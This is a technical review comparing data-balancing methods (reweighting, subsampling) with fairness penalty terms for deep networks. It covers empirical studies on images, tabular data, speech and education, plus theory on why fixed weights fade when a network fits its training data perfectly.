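The balancing method mattered at least as much as whether there was a loss term. Subsampling, reweighting and oversampling all aimed at equal cells, but their equalised odds gaps on CelebA were 4.8, 18.3 and 43.8 points respectively. Yang and colleagues suspect that oversampling makes the network overfit because it duplicates examples. If the study had balanced only by reweighting, a loss term would have had the best equalised odds result on three of the four tasks.

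The researchers conclude that data-side methods did best overall, partly because of Bias Mimicking, which they judged to have the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Bias Mimicking subsamples the data so that every class has the same mix of groups, but it also uses a special training procedure, so it isn't pure balancing. Adversarial training was the weakest of the methods that act during training. With age as the attribute, it left an equalised odds gap of 86 points. The researchers suggest that a network can reconstruct the group from combinations of other features, and that removing group information also removes features the network needs for the task.

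*A Large-scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Deep Learning Models*, a preprint by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), gives mixed evidence on how much the choice of metric matters. Its abstract reports that different metrics give significantly different results, but the preprint also reports that all five of its fairness metrics are positively correlated and that a method that does well on one tends to do well on the others. These findings can both be true, because a correlation across 13 methods allows large reversals between two of them. On CelebA, for example, one post-processing method had almost the same SPD as subsampling (18.5 points against 18.6) but a much larger equalised odds gap (52.4 points against 4.8).

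*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison for tabular data. It tested 17 existing methods on eight tasks, such as predicting income, reoffending and credit risk, and trained three classical models and four neural networks 50 times each. The methods included one balancing method, Kamiran–Calders reweighting, and two loss terms, the prejudice remover and an adversarial method.

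The table gives each method's average rank among the 17, where a lower number is better.

| Metric | Reweighting | Prejudice remover | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| Average odds difference | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Difference in error rates | 7 | 13 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 4 | 7 | 5 |

Reweighting ranked ahead of both loss terms on every metric listed, narrowly on statistical parity difference (SPD) and more clearly on average odds. The larger lead on average odds is a little surprising, because the weights were designed for statistical parity. One version of another in-training method, which searches for a classifier that meets a chosen fairness limit, ranked fourth on equal opportunity but 13th on accuracy.

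Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a crude baseline that any sensible method should beat. They replaced a random share of the original model's predictions with the most common label. As that share grows, fairness gaps shrink, but performance also falls. Reweighting either beat this baseline or improved both fairness and performance in 77% of cases, more than any other method. It made both fairness and performance worse in 12% of cases.

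However, reweighting had the best trade-off in only 13% of scenarios, compared with 18% for the prejudice remover and 16% for the adversarial method. So reweighting was usually a safe choice but seldom the best one, and a team with time to try several methods on its own data might well choose a loss term.

Despite the number of experiments, these results are limited evidence about deep networks. The rankings pool all seven models, and only four of those are neural networks, with five hidden layers of at most 64 units each. Chen and colleagues also separated the results by model, but that breakdown pools the 17 methods. In it, the networks' results were similar to those of logistic regression, while random forests had fewer good trade-offs. This is some reason to think the rankings hold for small networks, but it doesn't show that reweighting beat the prejudice remover on them.

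### Two recent comparisons with very small effects

In 2026, two groups of researchers tested reweighting and a loss term without favouring either, and found little to choose between them.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) studied the neural networks that hospitals increasingly use to clean up noisy scans, such as low-dose X-rays or fast MRI scans, before diagnosis. They fed the cleaned images to fixed diagnostic models and measured how the fairness of the diagnoses changed. They then fine-tuned only the network that cleans the images.

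One version of the fine-tuning drew patients so that every combination of sex, age and race appeared equally often. This balanced the sizes of the groups but ignored the diagnoses. The other version added the diagnostic model's ordinary loss and a penalty on the square of its largest equalised odds difference, computed from smoothed predictions. The table shows the median change in bias compared with diagnoses from the original images, pooled over tasks and models. (For tasks that involved outlining a tumour, the researchers used a ratio of the groups' errors instead of equalised odds.)

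| Attribute | No mitigation | Reweighting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | +24.1% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Age | −1.9% | 0.0% | −2.0% |
| Race | +3.3% | +1.1% | +0.5% |

The penalty did better than reweighting for all three attributes, but these are percentages of small numbers. The diagnostic classifiers had an average equalised odds gap of about 5 points between the sexes, so the penalty's advantage was roughly 0.15 points. For age, where the starting gap was 17 points, it was about a third of a point. On the MRI data, the penalty lowered a standard measure of image quality by 7.3% and diagnostic performance by 2.9%, compared with 0.8% and 2.0% for reweighting. On the X-rays, neither method noticeably lowered either measure.

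Most of the bias came from the diagnostic models themselves, which Wohlrapp and colleagues recommend correcting first. Neither method could therefore achieve much in their experiment, though the penalty did slightly better.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, found even smaller effects in education. They trained four types of network for knowledge tracing, which predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly and so helps decide what the student practises. They used two public datasets, one with 15.9 million answers from about 119,000 pupils and the other with about 167,000 assessment results from Open University students. The balancing method was again Kamiran–Calders reweighting, and the loss term was adversarial.

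The main metric was ABROCA. An ROC curve plots a group's true-positive rate against its false-positive rate at every threshold, and ABROCA is the area between two groups' curves. On the larger dataset, ABROCA was between 0.018 and 0.023 for pupils from poor families compared with other pupils, a small but statistically significant difference.

In the main experiments, neither remedy changed ABROCA by more than 0.0015, with one exception. The strongest adversarial penalty, applied to one of the networks on the Open University data, lowered ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004, but it also lowered the network's AUROC from 0.839 to 0.711. The drop in ABROCA was not statistically significant because the weakened model's ROC curves were so noisy.

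Dang and colleagues checked that the adversary worked. At full strength, it could guess a student's group no better than chance, so the penalty had little group information left to remove. They think the remaining disparity comes from something neither method can fix, such as noisier data for some groups.

The metric may explain the null result for reweighting, though. Kamiran–Calders weights work much like a separate threshold for each group, and an ROC curve already covers every threshold, so ABROCA can't measure their main effect. Before any mitigation, the networks had an SPD of about 11 points and an equalised odds gap of about 9 points between poorer and better-off pupils. Reweighting might have reduced either gap, but the published mitigation results cover only ABROCA and AUROC. The experiment is good evidence that neither remedy makes a network better at ranking disadvantaged students'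 answers, but it doesn't show whether either makes the network's decisions fairer.

### Papers that propose a loss term

Researchers who introduce a method usually report that it performs best, and they choose which other methods to include and how to measure success. Their comparisons deserve less weight than a benchmark by people who have no method of their own to promote, but these comparisons also cover newer ideas.

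*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty focused on the worst-served group. The researchers work at Adelaide University and the drug company GSK, which funded the research. In each batch, the program searches across age, race and sex together for the group whose positive patients have the lowest average score. It then penalises the network if that group's lowest-scoring positives fall below the highest-scoring negatives in the batch. A matching penalty applies to the group whose negatives score highest.

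The penalty uses smoothed versions of "lowest" and "highest", so that several patients contribute and not just the most extreme one. For scores s₁, s₂ and so on, measured as log-odds, they are

smooth maximum = log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …)

smooth minimum = −log(e^−s₁ + e^−s₂ + …)

Suppose two negatives have log-odds of −1 and 0, and the worst-served group has two positives at 1 and 2. The smooth maximum of the negatives is 0.31 and the smooth minimum of the positives is 0.69. The penalty is zero because the smooth minimum is higher than the smooth maximum. If the positive at 1 drops to −1, the smooth minimum falls to −1.05 and the penalty becomes 0.31 + 1.05 = 1.36.

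Unlike the gap penalties described earlier, this penalty would still apply to a network that served every group equally badly, because its positives and negatives would overlap. In that respect the method is closer to Group DRO, and it doesn't reward the network for making the better-served groups worse. The smooth maximum also grows with the number of patients in the batch. With 48 negatives all scoring −1, it is 2.9, so the penalty can stay active even when every positive outscores every negative. The penalty therefore partly encourages the network to separate positives from negatives in general.

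Kurian and colleagues tested it on 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma and about 82,000 chest X-rays. To measure equalised odds, they divided the lowest group's rate by the highest group's for both true positives and false positives, averaged the two ratios, and subtracted the result from one, so zero means parity. The table averages this measure over age, race and sex.

| Method | Eye scans: disparity | Eye scans: change in AUROC | Chest X-rays: disparity | Chest X-rays: change in AUROC |
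|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| FairBatch | 0.330 | −0.028 | 0.195 | −0.009 |
| Group DRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| JTT | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Adversarial | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| New penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new penalty had the smallest average disparity on both datasets and also lost the least AUROC. On the chest X-rays, however, the adversarial method left a smaller disparity between the sexes. The margins are also uncertain. On the X-rays, the standard error of the Group DRO average was 0.051, larger than the difference between that average and the new penalty's.

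The disparity measure uses ratios, which make small differences look large. If one group has a false-positive rate of 2% and another has 1%, the ratio is one half, and that alone adds 0.25 to the disparity, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. FairBatch, Group DRO and JTT also all set their weights according to how the model performs. Kurian and colleagues included no method with weights fixed by the dataset's composition, so their result shows that a penalty beat adaptive reweighting but does not show how it compares with data balancing in the usual sense.

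Fursule, Kshirsagar and Avila (2026) tested fixed weights in *Towards Trustworthy Audio Deepfake Detection*. They trained two detectors of artificial speech, AASIST and Wav2Vec2+ResNet18, on a dataset with nearly equal numbers of male and female speakers. Both detectors made more mistakes on women's voices. A statistical test found no gender imbalance in the training data, so the researchers predicted that reweighting would not help. They tried it anyway, using weights that equalise the four combinations of gender and label.

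They compared this with a per-batch penalty on the gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates, and with their own version, which collects predictions over a full pass through the data before computing the penalty. The error rate in the table is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the false-positive and false-negative rates are equal. All figures are percentages or percentage points, shown without plus or minus signs.

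| Detector | Training | Error, women | Error, men | Gap in false-positive rates | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | Ordinary | 24.9 | 21.4 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| AASIST | Reweighting | 27.8 | 23.9 | 12.7 | 3.1 |
| AASIST | Per-batch penalty | 30.9 | 26.5 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| AASIST | Whole-pass penalty | 25.8 | 23.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Ordinary | 28.4 | 27.0 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Reweighting | 31.1 | 29.5 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
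| Wav2Vec2 | Per-batch penalty | 25.9 | 25.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Whole-pass penalty | 31.7 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Reweighting raised the error rates of both genders on both detectors and widened every gap. This supports the idea that balancing can't help when imbalance isn't the cause. But although the genders were already balanced, the weights may also have shifted the balance between real and artificial speech. The evaluation data have about four artificial clips for every real one, and if the training data are similarly lopsided, equal-cell weights would have had this effect.

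The per-batch penalty was unstable, making AASIST considerably worse for everyone and Wav2Vec2 better for everyone. Fursule and colleagues blame the batch size of 24, which left only about six artificial clips per gender in each batch for estimating an error rate. Their whole-pass version did better on AASIST, though it also used a penalty five times as strong. On Wav2Vec2 it did worse than the per-batch penalty on every measure in the table, so their general claim that it outperforms per-batch methods holds for only one of the two detectors. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance.

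Setting a separate threshold for each gender, which needs no retraining, reduced the false-positive gap to 3.6 points on AASIST and 1.4 on Wav2Vec2. These gaps were smaller than those achieved by reweighting or the penalties, and the error rates were almost unchanged.

### Which approach led on each metric

The table sorts these results by metric and by who ran the comparison. It also includes the tests by Jung and colleagues from the previous section, showing results for their direct penalty on the largest difference between groups, not FairDRO. "Points" are percentage points. The table omits the knowledge tracing study because its mitigation results use none of the three metrics.

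| Metric | Type of study | Balancing led | Loss term led | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Independent (2) | Chen and colleagues: average rank 5 against 6 | – | Yang and colleagues: loss term by 5 to 6 points on two tasks, subsampling by 1 point on one, no real difference on one |
| SPD | Proposes a method (1) | – | – | Fursule and colleagues: reweighting by 6 points on one detector, per-batch penalty by 3 on the other |
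| Equalised odds | Independent (4) | Yang and colleagues: subsampling by 1 to 8 points on four tasks; Chen and colleagues: average rank 5 against 8, on average odds | Zhang and colleagues: gap closed, with a large loss of AUROC; Wohlrapp and colleagues: by less than half a point | – |
| Equalised odds | Proposes a method (3) | – | Jung and colleagues: by 2 to 6 points on four datasets; Kurian and colleagues: by 0.04 to 0.10 on a ratio scale, over Group DRO; Fursule and colleagues: by 2 to 4 points, false positives only | – |
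| Worst-group performance | Independent (1) | Zhang and colleagues: no loss term significantly better | – | – |
| Worst-group performance | Proposes a method (1) | – | – | Fursule and colleagues: reweighting by 3 points on one detector, per-batch penalty by 5 on the other |

The row for equalised odds has the most studies and the sharpest disagreement. The loss term did better in all three papers that propose a method, while the four independent studies split evenly. Some of this disagreement is probably because methods usually do better when their inventors test them, but the kind of balancing also differed. Balancing equalised only group sizes in the two independent studies where the loss term did better, but also took labels into account in the two where balancing did better. We would expect this pattern from the argument from independence.

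Jung and colleagues also balanced the cells, by reweighting, and a direct penalty still reduced the gap further on all four of their datasets. This is compatible with the study by Yang and colleagues, in which reweighting the cells also did worse than the best loss term on three tasks out of four, and only subsampling still did better. In deep networks, a loss term often beats reweighting, while subsampling can beat both. In theory, reweighting and subsampling give the cells the same total weight, so the difference between them must arise during training.

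## What happens when the network fits its training data perfectly

Large networks can classify every training example correctly, a state called interpolation. Every group then has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0 on the training data, so a penalty on unequal error rates is zero. Reweighting examples also has less effect, because the network no longer has to misclassify one example to get another right. Subsampling mostly avoids this loss of effectiveness, which helps explain why it can work better than reweighting to the same target distribution.

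An equalised odds penalty on average scores shrinks in much the same way. If the positives average 0.99 in one group and 0.97 in the other, they contribute only 0.02 to the penalty. The penalty's gradient with respect to each person's log-odds is proportional to f × (1 − f), where f is that person's score, so it is also close to zero.

### Statistical parity penalties stay active

Statistical parity compares predictions rather than errors, so even a perfect classifier has a gap of 30 points in the earlier example, where group A has 60 positives and group B has 30. The penalty therefore continues to affect training. Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) note this exception in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*.

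But an active penalty may not change any decisions. Suppose it penalizes the difference between the two groups' average scores, and the network is flexible enough to set each training score independently. When λ is below 0.5, the ordinary loss outweighs the penalty for every person, and the network still fits the data perfectly. Above 0.5, the network can reduce the total loss by lowering the scores of group A's positives and raising those of group B's negatives.

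Once λ reaches 0.65, the best solution gives group A's positives a score of 0.77 and group B's negatives a score of 0.23. Both groups then average 0.46, so the penalty is zero. With a threshold of 0.5, however, all 200 decisions stay the same and the gap in decisions is still 30 points, so the penalty has only made the network less confident. Real networks can't set every score independently, so the effect on new people could be different.

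### Penalties and network size

Veldanda and colleagues tested how network size affects MinDiff, the main fairness penalty in TensorFlow's toolkit. MinDiff uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to penalize differences between the two groups' score distributions among actual positives, so it aims at equal opportunity.

They trained versions of a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair in CelebA, varying the number of channels (feature detectors) in the first block of layers from 1 to 64. Networks with 11 or more channels could fit the training data perfectly. The table shows the percentage-point gap in miss rates between blond men and blond women on test photographs, and the overall test error.

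| Channels | Can fit training data perfectly | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 1.5 | Error, no penalty | Error, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 48.8 | 37.1 | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| 7 | No | 47.4 | 43.1 | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 9 | No | 44.8 | 42.4 | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 13 | Yes | 42.8 | 43.1 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| 19 | Yes | 44.0 | 41.3 | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 64 | Yes | 42.5 | 41.6 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

The MinDiff penalty cut the gap by nearly 12 points in the smallest of these networks and by about one point in the largest. The training curves support the explanation that MinDiff has nothing to reduce once the gap on the training data has closed. In an over-parameterised network, one with enough parameters to fit the data perfectly, the ordinary loss reached zero after about 20,000 of the 48,000 training steps, and the training gap vanished at the same time. In a smaller network, the training gap never closed.

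On CelebA, the contrast depends heavily on the five-channel network, because the reductions at seven and nine channels are within the uncertainty of the averages. The pattern is clearer on Waterbirds, where the penalty substantially reduced the gap in small models but had no effect in large ones. Even the best CelebA result left a gap of 37 points, so this penalty was fairly weak at the strengths tested. In the X-ray study by Zhang and colleagues, however, strong penalties did close the equalised odds gap in deep networks.

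### Do fairness penalties overfit?

A fairness penalty might also reduce unfairness on the training data but not on new people. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reports that this happens in deep networks and that penalties can make unfairness worse. The paper is one of the most direct criticisms of fairness terms in deep learning, but its best-known result is weaker than it looks.

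The researchers fine-tuned a DenseNet-121 to detect five conditions in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They trained on 80% of 223,413 images, validated on the other 20%, and tested on a separate set of 234 images labelled by radiologists. They measured fairness as the difference in AUC (also called AUROC) between men and women, averaged over the five conditions.

The experiments tested three penalties and "min-max" training. The equal-loss penalty is the difference between the groups' average losses. The equalised odds penalty targets differences in the groups' error rates, and the disparate impact penalty targets statistical parity through the ratio of the groups' average scores. Min-max training minimises the loss of whichever sex currently has the higher loss.

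Because the training gap was already tiny, the researchers also tried computing each penalty on the validation images and the ordinary loss on the training images. This should help if overfitting is the only problem.

| Method | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
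| Disparate impact penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
| Min-max training | 0.052 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Equal-loss penalty on validation images | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.062 |
| Equalised odds penalty on validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| Disparate impact penalty on validation images | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.054 |

On the test images, the equalised odds penalty nearly doubled the gap, and all three validation-set penalties did worse than ordinary training. Only the equal-loss penalty reduced the gap. It reduced the gap between the sexes most for consolidation, but it also widened the differences between age groups for that condition.

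The test set has only about 129 images of men and 105 of women. If a quarter of them show a given condition and the true AUC is 0.8 for both sexes, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.06. Most of the test gaps in the table are close to that. The gaps for single conditions also vary erratically. When the disparate impact penalty was made ten times as strong, the gap fell from 0.160 to 0.050 for edema but rose from 0.007 to 0.106 for consolidation.

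The validation set is far larger, with about 44,700 images, and the networks in the first five rows didn't train on it. On this set, the gap was 0.007 with ordinary training and between 0.005 and 0.011 with the other methods. Ordinary training left almost no difference between the sexes to correct, and the penalties barely changed it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that penalties make unfairness worse, and it can't show whether they would reduce a substantial gap.

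The equalised odds penalty can also push a network away from equal error rates. For false positives, it sums the scores of a group's negatives but divides by the size of the whole group, not by the number of negatives. It does the same for misses. The original classifier in the 60/30 example satisfies equalised odds exactly, but per 100 people it makes 4 false positives and 6 misses in group A, and 7 false positives and 3 misses in group B. The penalty is therefore 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 rather than zero.

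A perfect fit to the training data can't be the whole explanation. The networks didn't reach one, since their average training AUC was about 0.95, and a disparate impact penalty wouldn't fall to zero even if they had. The penalties also don't directly target a gap in AUC.

Face recognition gives better evidence that fairness on the training data can fail to carry over to new data. Cherepanova and colleagues trained networks to recognise people in CelebA photographs, then tested them on 9,177 photographs of 1,000 new people. With a ResNet-18, an equal-loss penalty removed the three-point gap in training accuracy between men and women, but the test gap fell only from 4.6 to 4.3 points. Training accuracy also dropped from about 96% to 80%.

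The sharpest reversal came from another change to the loss, which required the network to separate women's faces from one another by a wider margin. With a ResNet-152, this cut the gap from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set, but widened it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on unseen people. The smaller ResNet-18 showed the same reversal, but its gap on unseen people grew by only one point.

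Computing the penalty on held-out photographs didn't reliably help either. The weakest held-out penalty cut the ResNet-18's test gap from 4.8 to 4.3 points, but most stronger ones severely reduced accuracy. A network can also overfit the penalty on held-out images, since they influence its training.

### Why fixed weights fade

Reweighting has a related problem. For an example that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, the loss is close to e^(−m), where m is the log-odds in favour of the correct answer. Multiplying the loss by a weight w gives

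w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 50 therefore has the same effect as moving the example 3.9 log-odds closer to the decision boundary. This shift matters a lot early in training, when a typical m might be 2. But a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its log-odds, and the shift hardly matters once a typical m is 100.

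A linear classifier's training data are separable if some boundary puts every example on the correct side. In that case, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. This boundary depends only on where the examples are, so weighting them by any positive amounts leads to the same result.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary deep networks behave similarly. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on that number.

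Networks trained with different loss weights also came to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave the same label to a test image. Among networks that shared the same loss weights but started from different random values, 78% agreed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the label for each of the 17 weightings was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Still, even extreme loss weights apparently mattered little more than the random starting point. Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't restore the effect of weighting, since the network could fit the flipped labels too.

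Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay restored some of the effect, because it stops the network's weights from growing without limit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore it. Some effect also persisted in residual networks with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the signals between layers, but they couldn't explain why.

They weighted classes rather than demographic groups, but the argument applies to any positive weights. It also helps explain why reweighting depended so heavily on regularisation in Idrissi and colleagues' tests. Group DRO is vulnerable too, since Sagawa and colleagues found that it helped only with strong weight decay or early stopping.

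The fading can take a long time, though. Engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's test on sentence pairs, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect. Reweighting can therefore still work in many ordinary projects, including the three-pass fine-tuning that Jung and colleagues used for online comments.

### Why subsampling keeps its effect

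Subsampling removes examples, so it can move the maximum-margin boundary. Suppose the examples lie on a line, with the highest negative example at 2 and the lowest positive example at 4. The boundary is at 3, and reweighting the examples with weights above zero cannot move it. But if subsampling discards the negative example at 2 and the next highest is at 1, the boundary moves to 2.5.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain why discarding examples from larger cells tends to help small ones. A larger sample usually contains more extreme examples. If each cell followed a bell curve, the most extreme of CelebA's 71,629 women without blond hair would lie about 4.3 standard deviations from her cell's average, compared with about 3.4 for the most extreme of the 1,387 blond men. A boundary halfway between those extremes is about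 half a standard deviation too close to the blond men, so it misclassifies more of them. Cutting the larger cell to 1,387 examples makes the extremes similar.

When the classes are balanced but the groups within them aren't, the direction of the boundary also changes. The extreme examples in the large cells tilt it towards the spurious feature, such as the background in a picture of a bird. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that subsampling then reduces worst-group error if the data have tails like those of a bell curve and the cells differ enough in size. If the data have a sharp limit, as in a uniform distribution, large and small samples reach nearly the same extremes, so subsampling has no systematic advantage and can make the result slightly worse by discarding data.

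They checked this on trained ResNet-50 networks by retraining only the final layer on subsampled data. Worst-cell accuracy rose from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were almost the same when the final layer used only four combinations of features, so the theory's low-dimensional setting seems reasonable. The features also had visible tails. However, the experiment didn't include reweighting, and the proofs cover linear classifiers rather than whole deep networks.

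Byrd and Lipton tested both subsampling and reweighting. When they discarded many of the cat or dog images from the training set, the networks labelled more test images as the larger class. Adding weights to cancel the imbalance didn't rebalance the predictions. This supports the claim that the two methods differ in long training, even when the total weights match.

### Stopping early

If loss weights work early in training and fade later, stopping early should preserve their effect. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) analysed how the weights change the order in which a network learns. They trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two.

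Under ordinary training, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, to tell common digits from rare ones by step 150, and to tell the two rare digits apart at step 183. With weights that favoured the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70.

To explain this, the researchers used a simplified model that can choose its internal representation of each example freely and trains on squared error. In this model, each distinction has a strength that depends on how many examples support it, and the time needed to learn it is proportional to one divided by that strength. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the delay between learning the first and last distinctions, relative to the time for the first, is

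√R − 1

With weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, it becomes

√2 × √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1

which is never more than about 0.41. At R = 100, the last distinction takes 10 times as long as the first without weights but only about 1.3 times as long with them. The final solution is the same in both cases, so weights change when the model learns the rare classes, not what it eventually learns.

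The analysis covers class imbalance rather than demographic groups and describes learning on the training data. So it explains why early stopping can make reweighting useful, but not how to choose the stopping point for a fair classifier.

Veldanda and colleagues tested early stopping and other ways to keep networks trained with fairness penalties from fitting their training data perfectly. One of these, flooding, sets a floor b for the ordinary training loss. Whenever the loss falls below b, training reverses direction to raise it, so the network keeps making errors that the penalty can measure.

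To compare the methods, the researchers set separate thresholds for men and women on each trained CelebA network so that the two groups' miss rates differed by at most 10 percentage points. The table shows the overall test error, in per cent, after this adjustment. A lower figure means that the network meets the fairness limit with fewer mistakes.

| Training | 5 channels | 19 channels | 64 channels |
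|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.92 | 6.51 | 5.76 |
| MinDiff only | 6.36 | 6.54 | 6.07 |
| MinDiff, weak weight decay (0.001) | 5.82 | 6.53 | 5.08 |
| MinDiff, stronger weight decay (0.1) | 6.15 | 5.82 | 6.57 |
| MinDiff, early stopping | 6.37 | 5.63 | 4.70 |
| MinDiff, flooding at 0.1 | 6.30 | 5.25 | 4.67 |

Early stopping and flooding helped the larger networks considerably but did little for the smallest one, as we'd expect if they work by preventing a perfect fit. Weight decay also helped, but the best strength depended on network size. On Waterbirds, early stopping and weight decay worked well, while flooding made little difference. Smaller batches helped only networks that were barely large enough to fit the training data.

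These methods can improve a network even without a fairness penalty, and the table has no row for early stopping alone. But there is some indirect evidence that the penalty contributed. In the 64-channel network with early stopping, raising λ from 0.5 to 1.5 lowered the error from 5.45% to 4.70%. Without early stopping, the same change raised the error from 5.88% to 6.07%.

The error also depends on which loss decides when to stop training. The 4.70% error came from stopping when the ordinary loss on validation data stopped improving. When the rule used the total loss, including the penalty, the error was 6.80%, worse than with no early stopping.

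### Fairness overfitting and balanced batches

A more recent theory predicts how far a fairness gap might grow between training data and new data. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call this growth the fairness generalisation error and derive upper bounds on it. If we treat the group sizes as fixed, the simplest bound for statistical parity is

average growth in the gap ≤ [1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2)] × √(n × I / 2)

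where n_A and n_B are the group sizes and n is their total. I is the mutual information between the trained network and its training data, which measures how much the network's parameters depend on the particular people in the training set. A network that memorises its examples has a large I, so its bound is looser.

The first factor is smallest when the groups are the same size. If 200 people are split evenly between two groups, the bound is about 0.20 × √I, but if they are split 180 to 20, it is 0.51 × √I. For equalised odds, the bound depends on the smallest combination of group and label, so it can still be large with equal numbers of women and men if very few of the women have positive labels.

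An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, so a smaller upper bound after balancing doesn't prove that the error will fall. Laakom and colleagues therefore tested the idea on two tabular datasets, COMPAS and Adult, by drawing half of every batch from each group while training with a fairness penalty. The table shows the statistical parity gap between women and men on test data, in percentage points, first with ordinary batches and then with balanced ones.

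| Penalty | COMPAS, 250 people | COMPAS, 2,500 people | Adult, 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in mean scores | 5.6 → 4.2 | 2.6 → 0.3 | 3.8 → 2.0 |
| HSIC | 10.1 → 5.9 | 9.8 → 0.8 | 2.6 → 0.7 |
| Prejudice remover | 12.8 → 10.6 | 13.6 → 12.6 | 2.6 → 0.7 |

Balanced batches reduced the gap in every case, by about 90% for two of the penalties on the larger COMPAS sample. This is good evidence that the two remedies can work together, although the prejudice remover improved by only one point on that sample.

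Balancing probably didn't help mainly by reducing overfitting. Overfitting should be worst with the fewest training examples, but on COMPAS, balancing helped the first two penalties much more with 2,500 people than with 250. With ordinary batches, the HSIC gap also stayed close to 10 points as the sample grew, which suggests most of it didn't come from overfitting.

For HSIC, balancing may simply make the penalty stronger. With two groups, the simplest version of HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD², where p is one group's share of the batch. A COMPAS batch of 32 contains about six women, so moving to 16 women and 16 men makes the penalty about 2.7 times as strong at the same λ. The mean-score penalty has no such factor, and part of its gain may come from a less noisy estimate of the gap in each batch.

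Laakom and colleagues' tables don't include results for balanced batches without a penalty, or the accuracy of each network. So we can't tell how much balancing contributes by itself, or whether a larger λ with ordinary batches would have achieved the same result.

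## How the source of the bias decides which method works

Balancing the group-label cells makes the label independent of the group in the training data, regardless of why they were linked. Sex may predict disease because one hospital happened to treat sicker women, because women actually get the disease more often, or because doctors under-record it in men. Both balancing weights and fairness penalties help in some of these situations and do harm in others.

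### Which way the arrows point

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In a chest X-ray task, the arrow runs from the label to the features, because the disease changes the image. When the task is to predict whether readers will vote a product review helpful, the arrow runs from the features to the label, because readers see the text before they vote. In both tasks, a common cause or the way the data was selected can link the label to the sensitive attribute.

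The core features are the parts of the input that bear on the label and that the attribute doesn't affect. A classifier that uses only these avoids the shortcut, but the fairness criterion it satisfies depends on the direction of the arrow:

- If the label causes the features, the core features look the same in every group among people with the same label. The classifier therefore satisfies equalised odds, but it violates statistical parity if the disease is more common in one group.
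- If the features cause the label, and a common cause links label and attribute, the core features look the same in every group overall. The classifier therefore satisfies statistical parity, but usually not equalised odds.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* and conclude that training should penalise violations of equalised odds in the first kind of task and of statistical parity in the second. But if the link in a review task comes from selection, and the core features contain everything the text reveals about the label, the equalised odds penalty is the right one. An engineer therefore has to know how the link arose as well as the direction of causation.

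To test the rule, they fine-tuned BERT with MMD penalties. In one experiment, the network predicted a product's star rating from a review in which the researchers had altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a spurious signal. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the label causes the features. When the researchers reversed the signal, the best network with an equalised odds penalty changed its prediction for 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best network with a statistical parity penalty. The statistical parity penalty also reduced accuracy much more. In another task where the label causes the features, it made the network more sensitive to the spurious signal than training without a penalty.

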